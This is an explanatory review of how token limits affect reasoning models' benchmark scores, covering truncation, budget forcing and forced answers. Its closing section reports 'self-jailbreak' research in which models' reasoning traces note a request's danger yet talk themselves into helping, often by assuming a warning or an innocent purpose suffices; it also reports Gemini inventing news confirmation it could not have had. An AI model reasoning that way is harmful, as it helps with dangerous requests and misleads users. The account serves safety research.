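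O'Hare's test of ten models had a similar pattern of losses. Under a cap of 2,048 tokens, GLM-4.6 had 174 truncated replies and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had 16, while the other eight had none. O'Hare retried five of the GLM-4.6 replies, scored the rest as they were, and warned against reading the results as a clean ranking of ability.

GLM models had the most truncated replies in three separate studies, each of which tested a different version under a different length cap. The family may be prone to very long traces. But Guey et al. and Nepal et al. both used OpenRouter, which passes requests on to other companies' servers, so the hosting may have contributed to the truncation.

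## The view that the token limit is part of the task

Other testers would count those blank replies as failures, because the customer pays for every token of the trace and waits while the model writes it, but gets no answer. On this view, rerunning the question with a higher cap tests a slower and more expensive service, so a good result there doesn't cancel the original failure.

The view is strongest when the limit also applies in practice. A company that handles millions of requests must choose a cap and decide whether to turn thinking on before it knows how long any trace will be. If it sets the cap high enough for the longest traces, it pays for them. Sometimes the customer can't raise the cap, as with Gemini 3.8 Flash in Potash's guessing game.

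If the limit is part of the task, a fair comparison gives the same number of tokens to a model that thinks and a model that doesn't. Thinking then has to improve the answers enough to make up for the tokens it uses.

### Equal budgets

The case for equal budgets goes back to Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. To stop it thinking, they filled in its thinking stage with one sentence, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking", and the model continued from there with its solution. They called this method NoThinking.

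With no limit on tokens, normal thinking used 2.0 to 5.1 times as many tokens as NoThinking. NoThinking did about as well on two formal theorem-proving benchmarks, but it scored lower on the other five when given a single attempt.

Ma and colleagues then gave both methods the same token budget and used budget forcing to make the model answer when the budget ran out. On AMC 2023, a set of problems from American school mathematics contests, NoThinking scored 51.3% and normal thinking 28.9% with about 700 tokens. NoThinking generally stayed ahead below about 3,000 tokens, but at around 3,500, normal thinking did better on a single attempt. The exception was LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, where normal thinking led even at low budgets, probably because emptying the thinking stage hardly shortened the replies.

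On AMC, budget forcing made the thinking model answer from unfinished work, and it did worse than the same model going straight to a solution. Missing answers can't explain that gap, because both produced answers. This supports the view better than a count of blank replies would, because it shows that a tight limit can harm the reasoning as well as cut off the answer.

Later work has mostly narrowed the finding. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, tried NoThinking on Qwen3-0.6B, a far smaller model. NoThinking averaged 10.3% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.7% for normal thinking. But the test did not compare them at equal budgets, since normal replies averaged 5,890 tokens and NoThinking replies 1,156.

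The low score may also be partly an error. NoThinking got 37.8% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, but exactly zero on both AMC and the 675 problems of OlympiadBench. Another method for shortening traces also scored zero on those two benchmarks. It seems more likely that the software misread the answers than that the model solved over a third of the problems in one set and none in the other two.

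In a more informative comparison from the same paper, Zeng and colleagues ran the same weights, those of the hybrid model Qwen3-4B, with thinking switched on and off. The model scored 77.1% with thinking on, using 8,728 tokens on average, and 53.0% with thinking off, using 1,943. Thinking clearly helped when the tokens were available, so the equal-budget argument depends on how many tokens a customer can afford and how many the model needs before thinking improves its score.

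### A formula for the effect of a cap

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, worked out a way to estimate that point. Their name for the problem refers to the accuracy a model loses because its trace and answer share one limit. They used hybrid Qwen models, so they could turn thinking off without writing a false trace. Their formula needs four quantities:

- L is the number of tokens the model would write on a question if nothing stopped it. It covers the trace and the answer together.
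- F(b) is the share of questions for which L is no greater than the cap b. These are the replies that finish.
- a_c is the accuracy of the replies that finish.
- a_t is the accuracy of the replies that the cap cuts off.

Every reply either finishes or gets cut off. The finished replies make up a share F(b) of the total, and a fraction a_c of them are correct. The others make up 1 − F(b), and a fraction a_t of those are correct. Adding the two contributions gives the accuracy with thinking on:

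accuracy(b) = F(b)·a_c + (1 − F(b))·a_t

Nie and colleagues measured these values for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a benchmark of 1,319 primary-school word problems. With a cap of 512 tokens, 37.4% of replies finished, and 99.0% of those were correct. Of the replies that reached the cap, 31.8% were correct. The finished replies contribute 0.374 × 99.0% = 37.0 percentage points to overall accuracy and the capped replies contribute 0.626 × 31.8% = 19.9 points, for a total of 56.9%.

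The formula also gives the share of replies that must finish for thinking to win. Let N be the accuracy with thinking off at the same cap. Thinking wins if F·a_c + (1 − F)·a_t > N. Collecting the terms in F gives F·(a_c − a_t) > N − a_t, and so:

F > (N − a_t) / (a_c − a_t)

If the model scores 90% with thinking off, it does better with thinking on only if F, the share of replies that finish, is greater than (90 − 31.8) / (99.0 − 31.8) = 58.2 / 67.2, or about 86.6%. The actual score with thinking off was 93.1%, which raises the threshold to about 91.2%. At 512 tokens only 37.4% of replies finished, so the model scored much lower with thinking on. At 2,048 tokens 92.8% finished, and the two scores were level.

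The exact match at 512 tokens is not evidence for the formula. The three inputs come from the same run as the total, so the formula has to reproduce that total, as Nie and colleagues acknowledge. The formula makes a prediction only when someone uses values from one cap to estimate the accuracy at another.

a_t also depends on a generous marking rule. If a reply ended without a recognisable final answer, the software took the last number in the output. A customer who cannot see the trace would have received none of those answers. If unfinished replies were marked wrong, accuracy at 512 tokens would be 37.0%, and thinking would beat a score of 90% only if more than 90.9% of replies finished.

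Nie and colleagues report much lower accuracy, under 6%, without this kind of help. Rejecting the cut-off replies can't fully explain that figure, because the finished replies alone contribute 37 points. Only 6.1% of all replies contained an explicit final-answer marker, so the stricter rule probably rejected most of the finished replies as well.

They also tested whether thinking scored lower only because the answers did not fit. They describe a run with the same 512-token cap in which the last 256 tokens were reserved for the answer. It scored 56.0%, the same as an ordinary run in the same experiment. The average number of tokens and the share of replies that reached the cap were also identical, which would be unlikely if the model had stopped thinking at 256 tokens, so the reservation may not have taken effect.

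### Where thinking catches up

The table gives Qwen3-8B's percentage accuracy with thinking off and on at the same token cap. The BIG-Bench Hard column covers five tasks from a collection of reasoning problems, such as working out dates or following objects as people swap them. The MATH-500 results at caps up to 1,024 tokens come from different hardware than those at higher caps.

| Cap, in tokens | GSM8K off | GSM8K on | MATH-500 off | MATH-500 on | BIG-Bench Hard off | BIG-Bench Hard on |
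|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 87.5 | 18.0 | 16.6 | 4.2 | 49.9 | 16.6 |
| 512 | 93.1 | 56.9 | 40.6 | 6.2 | 66.4 | 45.8 |
| 1,024 | – | – | 59.8 | 18.0 | 75.1 | 73.6 |
| 2,048 | about 93 | 93.1 | 68.4 | 54.8 | 75.1 | 86.0 |
| 4,096 | – | – | 68.6 | 71.0 | – | – |

The model does as well with thinking on as with it off once the cap reaches about 2,048 tokens on GSM8K, between 2,048 and 4,096 on MATH-500, and between 1,024 and 2,048 on the BIG-Bench Hard tasks. On GSM8K, thinking only matches the results without it, and it uses 744 tokens per question compared with 153. A customer who cares about cost would turn thinking off for those questions at any cap.

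The MATH-500 crossover is less certain than it looks in the table. A lead of 2.4 points is 12 of the 500 questions. At 2,048 tokens, two runs with thinking on scored 54.8% and 44.0% on different hardware, and Nie and colleagues advise allowing for differences of about 5 to 10 points between runs. Differences of that size would not erase the much larger gaps at low caps.

Nie and colleagues expect harder tasks to need higher token caps before thinking improves scores, and MATH-500 fits that. But the BIG-Bench Hard tasks cross over at a lower cap than GSM8K, although the model scores lower on them with thinking off. By the formula, about 91% of thinking replies must finish on GSM8K to match the non-thinking score, because that score is already so high. On BIG-Bench Hard, where the non-thinking score levels off at 75.1%, the requirement is only about 70%, using the values measured at 512 tokens.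 The crossover therefore depends on how much thinking can raise the score as well as on how long it takes.

The effect of thinking varies widely across BIG-Bench Hard tasks. When the model had to follow three objects through a series of swaps with a limit of 256 tokens, it scored 88.8% without thinking and 0.8% with it. At 2,048 tokens, it scored 94.8% without thinking and 99.2% with it. Thinking already raised the score by 16 points at 1,024 tokens on questions about dates, but still lowered it by 3.7 points at 2,048 on questions about cause and effect. A company would have to test the model on its own questions to find out whether thinking helps at a given limit.

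The effect was larger for two newer models. With 512 tokens, Qwen3.5-27B scored 95.5% on GSM8K with thinking off and 18.4% with it on, because only 0.7% of its thinking replies finished. At 4,096 tokens, turning thinking on still lowered its score from 98.0% to 87.5%. Qwen3.5-9B lost about as much as the 27B model when thinking was turned on at 512 tokens.

Nie and colleagues conclude that the loss grows with the size of the model, but their results suggest that newer Qwen models may write longer traces whatever their size. The 8B model belongs to the Qwen3 generation, and the 9B and 27B models belong to Qwen3.5. In a smaller test at 512 tokens, Qwen3-32B scored 98.3% with thinking off and 60.0% with it on. This gap of 38.3 points is close to the 36.2-point gap for the 8B model from the same generation.

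To find a crossover, a tester needs a model that can run with and without thinking. Nie and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has no built-in off mode. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 28.4% at 1,024 tokens to 49.0% at 4,096, so the lower limit was clearly preventing some correct answers. But they had no non-thinking score for the same weights, so they could not say whether the model would have done better without thinking. For an always-thinking model, a tester could use another model's score as N in the formula. That would help a customer choose between the two models, but it wouldn't isolate the effect of thinking.

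### Cutting the reasoning of commercial models

Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Chains*, tested larger commercial models: GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1. They used system prompts to have each model reason freely, only in code, only in written comments, in both, or not at all. For each model and style, they measured how many tokens a reply took with no limit, then capped replies at 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of that length. The capped tests used problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest.

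At half its usual length, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 53% with no reasoning and 17% with free reasoning cut to that length. At 30% of its usual length, it scored 47% and 7%. With 10% of its usual tokens, Gemini 3 Flash scored 67% with no reasoning and 17% with free reasoning.

Grok 4.1 was the exception, scoring 80–90% at the 30% cap when it reasoned freely, in code or in comments. With free reasoning, it still scored 83% at the 10% cap. GPT-5.1 scored 10–27% at the 30% cap.

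The samples seem to be small, since every percentage here fits a test of 30 questions, the number of problems in one year's AIME. If so, DeepSeek's scores of 53% and 17% are 16 and 5 correct answers. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, but smaller differences in the paper could be.

Su and colleagues suggest that incomplete reasoning misleads a model. A calculation might be cut off before the model has worked out a value, and the model then invents a conclusion. Their measure can't show this, because it scores both wrong and missing answers as zero. A model that ran out of tokens mid-trace would also score zero without having been misled. To support their explanation, they would need to show that the truncated replies contained wrong answers.

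The caps were also set as a percentage of each model's usual length, so the models did not have equal budgets. Half of a long trace is normally many more tokens than half of a bare answer, so DeepSeek probably had more tokens in the condition where it did worse. This supports the view, because the extra tokens didn't help a model that couldn't finish. But no customer sets a limit this way, and it favours wordy models. If Grok normally writes several times more than it needs, it could lose 70% of its tokens and still have enough.

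The cap may also not have fully applied to Grok's reasoning. Zeng and colleagues told several commercial models to think for no more than 2,048 tokens. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 9,361 tokens on AIME, while the others all stayed below the limit. This may be a different version of Grok, reached through a different service, and it solved only 10% of the AIME problems. Still, anyone citing Grok as evidence that a model can cope with a tight cap should first check how many tokens it used.

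### Cutting a reply short and asking for a short one

A token cap does not by itself make a model shorten its reasoning. In the GSM8K tests, the cap was a setting in the software that ran the model, so the model wrote the same opening tokens it would have written with unlimited room, and then stopped. Similarly, a student who plans for a three-hour exam but has the paper taken away after one hour will do worse than one who knew about the one-hour limit from the start.

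Zeng and colleagues show how much this can matter. With a cap of 8,192 tokens, Qwen3-4B averaged 62.4% over four mathematics benchmarks and used 6,132 tokens per reply. With a hard cap of 2,048, the same model averaged 31.9%, and 93.3% of its replies reached the cap. On MATH-500 it fell from 92.0% to 59.0%, and on AIME from 30.0% to 10.0%. (At least a quarter of the replies that hit the cap must have counted as correct, so the marking software probably accepted answers it found in unfinished text.)

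They then trained the model to be brief by protecting or rewarding the parts of a trace where it was relatively confident, and penalising the rest once a reply grew too long. Two versions of this training produced models that averaged 61.0% and 62.3% with about 2,000 tokens per reply. So a model of this size can learn to do most of the same mathematics in about a third of the tokens.

That comparison slightly favors the trained models. Their replies averaged about 2,000 tokens, but the cap was still 8,192. On AIME their averages were 2,253 and 2,532, so many of those replies would have exceeded a hard cap of 2,048. The trained models would also lose some accuracy under that cap, though surely much less than the original model.

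Asking for brevity in the prompt may work less well than training for it. Zeng and colleagues told commercial models, including Gemini 3 Flash, to stay within 2,048 tokens. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 2,039 tokens on AIME and solved one of the 30 problems. An average so close to the limit suggests that a hard cap cut off most of its replies despite the instruction. Two large open-weight models, Kimi K2 Thinking and Qwen3-Next-80B, did not get this instruction. Both averaged exactly 2,048 tokens on AIME and solved none of the problems, so a hard cap must have stopped every reply.

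Whether this counts against the models depends on what the tester wants to know. Qwen3-4B's score of 31.9% is a poor measure of its mathematical ability, because training recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, but it is a reasonable measure of what a customer would get from the model before that training, with the same cap. None of these studies tested one model at one hard cap both with and without a warning, which would separate the accuracy lost to the cap itself from the accuracy lost because the model wasn't told about it.

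### From tight caps to generous ones

Both a_c and a_t change with the cap because harder questions tend to have longer traces, which makes their replies more likely to be cut off. A tester therefore can't measure the two values once, using little compute, and rely on the formula to estimate accuracy at higher caps. On MATH-500, which sorts its problems into five difficulty levels, Qwen3-8B with thinking on and a 2,048-token cap solved 81.4% of the problems in the easiest level and 21.6% in the hardest. Some of that gap would exist without a cap, but the cap mainly cuts off replies to the hard problems.

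The replies that finish under a low cap are therefore mostly to easy questions, which makes a_c look high. As the cap rises, replies to harder questions also finish, and a_c falls. The replies that are still cut off get further into the problem, so more of them contain the right number and a_t can rise.

Both changes appeared on MATH-500. At 1,024 tokens, F was 0.2%, a_c was 100% and a_t was 17.8%. The 100% comes from one reply, since 0.2% of 500 questions is one question. At 2,048 tokens, F rose to 17.8%, a_c fell to 78.7% and a_t rose to 36.5%. Putting the new F into the formula with the old accuracies gives 0.178 × 100% + 0.822 × 17.8% = 32.4%. The measured score at 2,048 tokens was 44.0%, so the estimate was almost 12 points too low.

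The formula did better when the values were steadier. On the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, Nie and colleagues used the accuracies measured at 512 tokens to predict the scores at longer caps, and missed by 4.3 points at 1,024 tokens and 0.8 points at 2,048. On GSM8K, they estimated the whole range of caps from random samples of 50 questions, with a typical error of about 3.5 points. A small pilot can therefore help find a sensible cap, if a fair number of its replies finish.

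A tight token limit can also rank models in the wrong order for customers who can pay for more tokens. With a 2,048-token limit, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 54.4% on the four mathematics benchmarks used by Zeng and colleagues, while a Qwen3-8B model they had trained to be brief averaged 62.7%. When they raised Gemini's limit to 8,192 tokens, its average rose to 88.0% and its AIME score rose from 10% to 80%, though its average reply grew only from 1,586 to 2,581 tokens. A customer with a firm limit of 2,000 tokens should probably still prefer the Qwen model, but the ranking would mislead anyone who can pay for another thousand tokens per reply on average.

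The view holds for a limit that some customer actually has, but most of these limits look too low to be one. The largest cap that Nie and colleagues used was 4,096 tokens, and Zeng and colleagues ran their main tests at up to 8,192. A developer who follows OpenAI's advice to start with at least 25,000 would be well past every crossover measured on Qwen3-8B, so a loss at 512 tokens would be very weak evidence about the replies that developer receives.

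## Whether stopping the thinking early saves the answer

The two views disagree about who is to blame for a blank reply, but whoever runs the model can often prevent one with budget forcing, which makes the model answer from an unfinished trace. A tester can then keep a tight limit on thinking and still get a reply worth scoring, provided the forced answer is nearly as good as the one the model would have reached by itself, and not little better than a guess.

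### How software forces an answer

In *s1: Simple Test-Time Scaling* (January 2025), Muennighoff and colleagues coined the term "budget forcing" for shortening a reasoning trace by adding the end marker, or prolonging it by adding the word "Wait" when the model tries to finish. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested prolonging on five open-weight models in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*. Adding "Wait" up to 12 times did not steadily improve accuracy on factual questions.

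Only the shortening version can prevent a blank answer. After the software inserts the end marker, as PaddlePaddle's does, it can add a short prompt such as "Final answer:". The model then writes its answer using tokens reserved for it, which the trace cannot use up. Some systems leave out the prompt, which matters a good deal. The tester also has to decide how to divide the tokens between the trace and the answer. In *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) started from a total of 16,384 tokens and, for most of their models, let the trace use up to 60% of it, or about 9,830 tokens. That left about 6,550 for the answer.

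vLLM gained a built-in limit only recently. In *Thinking Token limit setting*, a forum thread from February 2026, a support bot told a user that version 0.15.0 had none. It suggested sending two requests instead, one to generate the trace up to the limit and another to make the model stop reasoning and answer. The user was running a Qwen model that always thinks and had asked it to "Just reply with OK", with a cap of 100 tokens. The model spent all 100 on working out what the request meant. vLLM then returned the unfinished trace in the field meant for the answer, so a program that looks only for empty text would have missed the failure.

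By May 2026, recent vLLM releases let users set a reasoning budget that ends the trace after a chosen number of tokens. The setting may not always take effect, since version 0.18.0 did not apply one user's budget and gave no warning.

### Traces that never end

In *Mellum 2 Technical Report*, Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026) at JetBrains compared their own model with others of similar size. On some prompts, the thinking versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B never wrote the end marker and kept reasoning until they filled the context window. The team used vLLM's budget to deal with this problem, which no output cap could have fixed.

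The researchers gave every thinking model a budget of 32,000 tokens. They call the number arbitrary, because Qwen publishes no recommended limit for models this small. With this budget, Qwen3.5-4B solved 68.3% of 60 AIME problems, compared with 38.3% with thinking off. If GLM 5.3's longest traces in Nepal and colleagues' test would also never have ended, forcing the model to stop thinking would have produced replies that a higher cap could not.

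Kojic and colleagues don't report how many prompts caused the problem, and they describe the scores without the budget only as near zero. Scores that low are hard to reconcile with a failure on only "a non-trivial fraction of prompts". They suggest that Qwen may have given its smallest models too little reinforcement learning on their own output, since the larger ones end their traces more reliably.

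The test settings may also have contributed. The researchers used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, and this can trap it in a loop. Zhao and colleagues followed Qwen's recommendations for the larger Qwen3 models and added some randomness.

### What a partial trace is worth

A budget of 32,000 tokens leaves room for most useful reasoning. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2026) tested much tighter limits on a task simple enough to check every step. The researchers told a model what an item was worth to it, listed five or seven possible bids with the estimated chance that each would win, and asked for the bid with the highest expected profit. The expected profit is p × (v − b), where p is the chance of winning, v is the item's worth and b is the bid.

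Suppose the item is worth $100. A bid of $60 with a 50% chance of winning has an expected profit of 0.50 × $40 = $20. A bid of $90 with a 95% chance has an expected profit of 0.95 × $10 = $9.50. The lower bid is better, although it wins less often.

The researchers built 216 menus of bids from eBay closing prices and showed each in three different orders, which gave 648 decisions per model and budget. They tested six open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. After forcing a trace of up to 768 tokens, they asked for one letter and took whichever letter on the menu the model rated most likely. Every trace therefore led to an answer, so the test measured only how good the answers were.

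They scored a bid by its expected profit as a share of the best available on the menu, using auctions they had held back. Call a model's average score q(c) when it has c thinking tokens. A simple calculator, which works out every profit and picks the highest, scored 0.981. The share of the calculator's lead that thinking recovers is:

gap recovered = (q(c) − q(0)) / (0.981 − q(0))

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 0.775 with no thinking and 0.950 with 768 tokens of thinking. The 768 tokens therefore recovered 85% of the gap between 0.775 and 0.981 (0.175 / 0.206).

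The table gives the percentage of the gap that each model recovered. In the first three columns of results, the researchers asked for the letter without first inserting the end marker. In the last column, the models could end their own traces within 4,096 tokens.

| Model | 256 tokens | 512 tokens | 768 tokens | 768 tokens, with end marker | Own stop, up to 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −9 | 30 | 85 | 91 | 99 |
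| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 15 | 17 | 42 | 84 | 91 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8 | 50 | 72 | 72 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 28 | 66 | 77 | 100 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8 | 36 | 72 | 86 | 100 |
| Granite-3.2-8B | 3 | 56 | 65 | 70 | – |

Forcing the models to stop thinking at 256 tokens produced an answer every time, but the answers were hardly better than those given with no thinking. The models needed more tokens to consider all the options. Half of Qwen3-8B's traces had covered every option by 656 tokens when there were five bids, and by 840 when there were seven.

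Forcing an answer worked much better once the models had nearly finished. In another run, Khaleti and colleagues let the models stop by themselves but cut off any output that reached 1,024 tokens, and then asked for the letter. DeepSeek's model reached that limit in 86% of decisions and still recovered 96% of the gap. Qwen3-8B reached it in 73% and recovered 87%. An ordinary output cap would have left most of those replies incomplete.

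A higher token limit was still better. When the limit was high enough, the Qwen and DeepSeek models typically stopped after 980 to 1,390 tokens, which cost roughly one US cent or less per decision.

These results can't show whether the models would do better with thinking turned off. In the zero-token condition, the models had to give a letter without showing any work, and they scored little better than chance. A hybrid model with thinking off, however, could have worked through the profits in its visible answer.

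### Values computed but not used

Khaleti and colleagues also looked for the point at which each wrong answer went wrong. They used software to find the profits written in the 768-token traces, then sorted the lost value into four causes:

- The model had not yet written the best bid's profit.
- It had miscalculated, so another bid looked better.
- It had written the best bid's profit and that profit was the highest so far, but it had not finished the list and answered with a different bid.
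- It had finished the list, with the best bid on top, and still answered with a different one.

The first cause accounted for 2% to 34% of the loss, depending on the model. Miscalculation accounted for at most 5%, except in Granite, where it was 22%. The last two causes, in which the partial trace already pointed to the right bid but the model gave a different one, together accounted for most of the loss, between 62% and 93%.

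In one case, Qwen3-4B had found that option A was the best so far when the limit stopped it partway through option E. It answered C, the highest bid on the menu. When the researchers let the same trace continue, the model finished E and picked A.

The wording of the forced stop explains some of this, above all for Phi-4-mini-reasoning. When a choice appeared in Phi's trace, it was right 94% of the time, but the letter Phi then gave was right only 55% of the time. The researchers had asked for the letter while the trace was still open. When they inserted the end marker before asking, Phi's recovery rose from 42% to 84%, and the range across all six models rose from 42–85% to 70–91%. They did not remeasure the zero-token score with the marker, so part of this gain may come from a clearer question rather than better use of the trace.

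Two other remedies were less successful. Asking the model to finish by listing every option's profit cut Qwen3-8B's recovery from 66% to 44%, because its longer lists didn't fit. The researchers also wrote a program that picked the bid with the highest profit in the trace. On a separate set of synthetic auctions, its picks were worse than the answers given by four of the six models.

The program was more useful for flagging answers that were likely to be wrong. When its pick differed from the model's answer, the model was wrong in 58% to 89% of cases. Replacing those answers with the calculator's bid raised recovery to between 84% and 100%, but most testers have no calculator that can compute the right answer.

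When the Qwen and DeepSeek models answered wrongly, they chose the highest bid on the menu 40% to 48% of the time, compared with about 18% if they had picked a wrong bid at random. A tester therefore can't assume that the errors in forced answers will average out.

The same tests on a simulated advertising market gave similar results, with 76% to 95% of the gap recovered at 768 tokens when the end marker came first. But the task is narrow, the models are small, and each market had only three products. Larger models may make better use of an unfinished trace.

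### When the model keeps thinking after the marker

The end marker doesn't always end the reasoning. Koh and colleagues inserted it into the traces of four open-weight models on 2,087 questions from five mathematics and science benchmarks. They used two methods that try to stop a trace when the model already has its answer. DEER prompts the model for a trial answer whenever it writes "Wait", and stops the trace if the model's confidence in that answer is high enough. DynaSoR prompts for an answer every 256 tokens and stops the trace after three matching answers in a row. If neither method had stopped the trace by the thinking limit, the software inserted the marker there, as in ordinary budget forcing.

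Some models kept reasoning in the answer, wrote a second end marker, and only then answered normally. The researchers call this spurious termination. It never happened when a model had ended its own trace. With DEER, it affected an average of 33.9% of replies from QwQ-32B and 16.3% from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, but under 3% from Qwen3-14B and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The two 14B models behaved very differently, so size can't be the whole explanation.

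Stops at the thinking limit also caused the problem, but less often. They accounted for only 10 of the 178 affected replies from the 14B DeepSeek model with DEER.

The text before the second marker looks like a continuation of the trace. On AIME, the affected replies from the 14B DeepSeek model had a median of 4,674 tokens before the second marker and 463 after it. The first part contained "Wait" a median of 22 times and the second part not at all. Affected replies were also more common when the early stop had removed more of the trace. On MATH-500, their rate was low when the stop removed less than a fifth of the trace and about 40% when it removed more than nine-tenths.

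When the model writes a second marker, its answer can be too long for the tokens reserved for it. With DEER on MATH-500, the 14B model's median answer length was 223 tokens normally and 1,187 with a second marker. On AIME, the medians were 415 and 4,892. A tester who reserved 1,000 tokens for the answer would lose more than half of the replies with a second marker on both benchmarks.

Depending on the model and method, between 14 and 50 of the 2,087 replies (at most 2.4%) contained "Wait" in the answer and reached the answer's length limit without a second marker. A forced stop can therefore still fail to produce an answer, but it rarely does when the limit is this high.

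The extra reasoning also reduces the savings. DEER cut QwQ-32B's average trace from 4,868 tokens to 2,707 without lowering its accuracy. But the average answer grew from 636 tokens to 2,282, so the whole reply was only about 9% shorter.

### Making the marker work

Koh and colleagues suspected that the models were paying too little attention to the inserted marker. In a language model, attention sets how much each earlier token influences the next one. The model gives every earlier token j a score s_j and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

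weight of token j = exp(s_j) / (sum of exp(s_k) over all earlier tokens k)

The researchers added a constant, α, to the marker's score while the model wrote its answer, and left the other scores unchanged. This multiplies the numerator of the marker's fraction by exp(α), which is about 7 when α is 2 and about 55 when α is 4. They used an α of 4 for the 14B DeepSeek model.

With DEER, the change cut that model's rate of second markers from 16.3% to 3.8% and nearly halved the average length of its answers. Boosting the token ten places before the marker, or the one that opened the trace, did not clearly help, so the effect seems specific to the end marker. QwQ-32B's rate fell only from 33.9% to 28.0%. It also wrote a second marker in 60.3% of replies when the researchers skipped its thinking stage, which suggests that it learned the habit in training.

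The extra reasoning had sometimes helped. Among the 99 MATH-500 replies in which the 14B model had written a second marker, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8% after the change. Accuracy on the other 401 rose from 86.3% to 89.5%, which roughly offset the loss. The model had apparently been using the answer to finish reasoning that the early stop had interrupted.

The researchers also tried simpler changes to the forced stop. The table gives averages over the five benchmarks for the 14B DeepSeek model with DEER.

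| Change | Accuracy, % | Replies with a second marker, % | Average answer, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 16.3 | 1,252 |
| More attention to the marker | 75.1 | 3.8 | 667 |
| Two markers in a row | 73.3 | 4.4 | 761 |
| A phrase before the marker that leads into the answer | 74.6 | 0.1 | 444 |
| An answer template after the marker | 74.2 | 1.6 | 136 |
| A ban on writing another marker | 69.4 | 0.0 | 2,189 |

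A short phrase worked about as well as changing the model's attention and is far easier to add. The first five rows differ too little in accuracy to be ranked, since a single AIME question moves the average by 0.7 points. The ban made answers longer and less accurate, so the second marker is a symptom of unfinished reasoning, not its cause.

### A different kind of answer

A model that runs out of thinking tokens may also answer that it doesn't know. Zhao and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash how much a bail bond was in a 2006 court case, and told it to answer only if it was sure. With a thinking budget of 256 tokens, it replied "I don't know". With 512 tokens, it answered $2,000,000, but the correct figure was $3,000. The summary of the longer trace included the claim that several news organisations had confirmed the amount, although the model had no access to outside sources.

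The tighter limit gave the better reply to that question, but a test that credits only correct answers would count both replies as failures.

Gemini 2.5 Pro responded differently to a tight limit. The researchers asked who would have been British prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. At 256 tokens, the summary of its trace ended after the model worked out the new birth year, 1958, and the model incorrectly answered Harold Macmillan. At 512 tokens, it correctly answered Harold Wilson. At a low budget on FRAMES, a benchmark of questions that need several facts, Flash declined to answer 41.2% of questions and Pro declined 25.6%.

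The budget may not have interrupted these traces. Google releases only summaries, and a summary that ends early doesn't prove that the trace did. At the 256-token setting, Flash averaged about 192 thinking tokens on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, so many of its traces must have ended before the limit. The budget may instead have led the model to generate shorter traces, which would be a different effect from a forced stop.

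Other models also declined more often when they thought less, even without a token budget. GPT-5 left 75% of FRAMES questions unanswered at minimal effort and about 20% at low effort. When gpt-oss-20b was switched from low to high effort on SimpleQA, 95% of its new wrong answers were to questions it had declined at low effort.

GPT-5 was the newest model in the study, so it is unclear whether current models react the same way. Testers can't simply repeat the experiment on Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which reportedly rejects thinking budgets. Anyone who uses a forced stop to remove blanks should count "I don't know" separately from wrong answers, because the stop can change how often each occurs.

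### Who can force an answer

Budget forcing requires control over the trace. Someone who runs an open-weight model can count its thinking tokens, insert the marker and let the model continue. The support bot's two-request method needs similar access because the second request has to include the unfinished trace. Changing the model's attention requires even more access, and Koh and colleagues had to switch from vLLM to other software to do it.

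Anthropic's customers can't use the two-request method on its recent models, because they receive at most a summary of the trace and the models reject prefilled replies. OpenAI also hides the trace, so its customers have no unfinished reasoning to send back. With these services, only the company can force an answer, as Qwen does with its strict thinking budget.

A tester who gets a blank reply from Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra therefore cannot ask for an answer based on the unfinished trace. This makes it harder to blame the tester when the cap is already as high as the service allows. With an open-weight model, the tester could have forced an answer, so a blank is due more to how the tester set up the software.

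## Whether thinking makes a model more willing to help with harmful requests

Most of the tests so far used questions with a correct answer, and thinking usually improved the score once the model had enough tokens to finish. The best reply to a harmful request is normally a refusal, and it isn't obvious that thinking longer makes a model more likely to refuse.

### Three accounts of what thinking does

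The optimistic account goes back to deliberative alignment, introduced by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI in December 2024, which trains models to recall written safety rules and reason about them before answering. Many requests are hard to judge at a glance. A question about poisons may come from a worried parent, and a request that sounds like schoolwork may be dangerous. A model that answers immediately has to go by how the request looks, but one that thinks first can work out what the user wants, find the rule that applies and check its planned answer against it. If this works, the model should help with fewer harmful requests and refuse fewer harmless ones.

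Others argue that a model can reason its way into helping with a harmful request. Mao, Zhang and colleagues call this self-jailbreak in *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025). They tested models on 2,000 requests from WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful requests written to get past a model's safeguards. One model judged whether each answer was harmful, and another checked whether the reasoning trace had identified the danger. In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analysed, the trace had identified the danger and the model helped anyway. For DeepSeek-R1, the share was 93.7%.

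In 57% to 59% of the self-jailbreak cases, depending on the model, the reasoning in the trace was that a warning would be enough to make a harmful answer acceptable. In another 37% to 41%, the reasoning relied on an assumption that the user had an innocent purpose, such as study. In the few remaining cases, the logic was muddled.

The third account is that the model mostly settles the outcome before its reasoning trace develops. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) argues that later thinking tends to continue on a course the model has already taken. If so, the model would usually make the same decision without carefully weighing rules or persuading itself.

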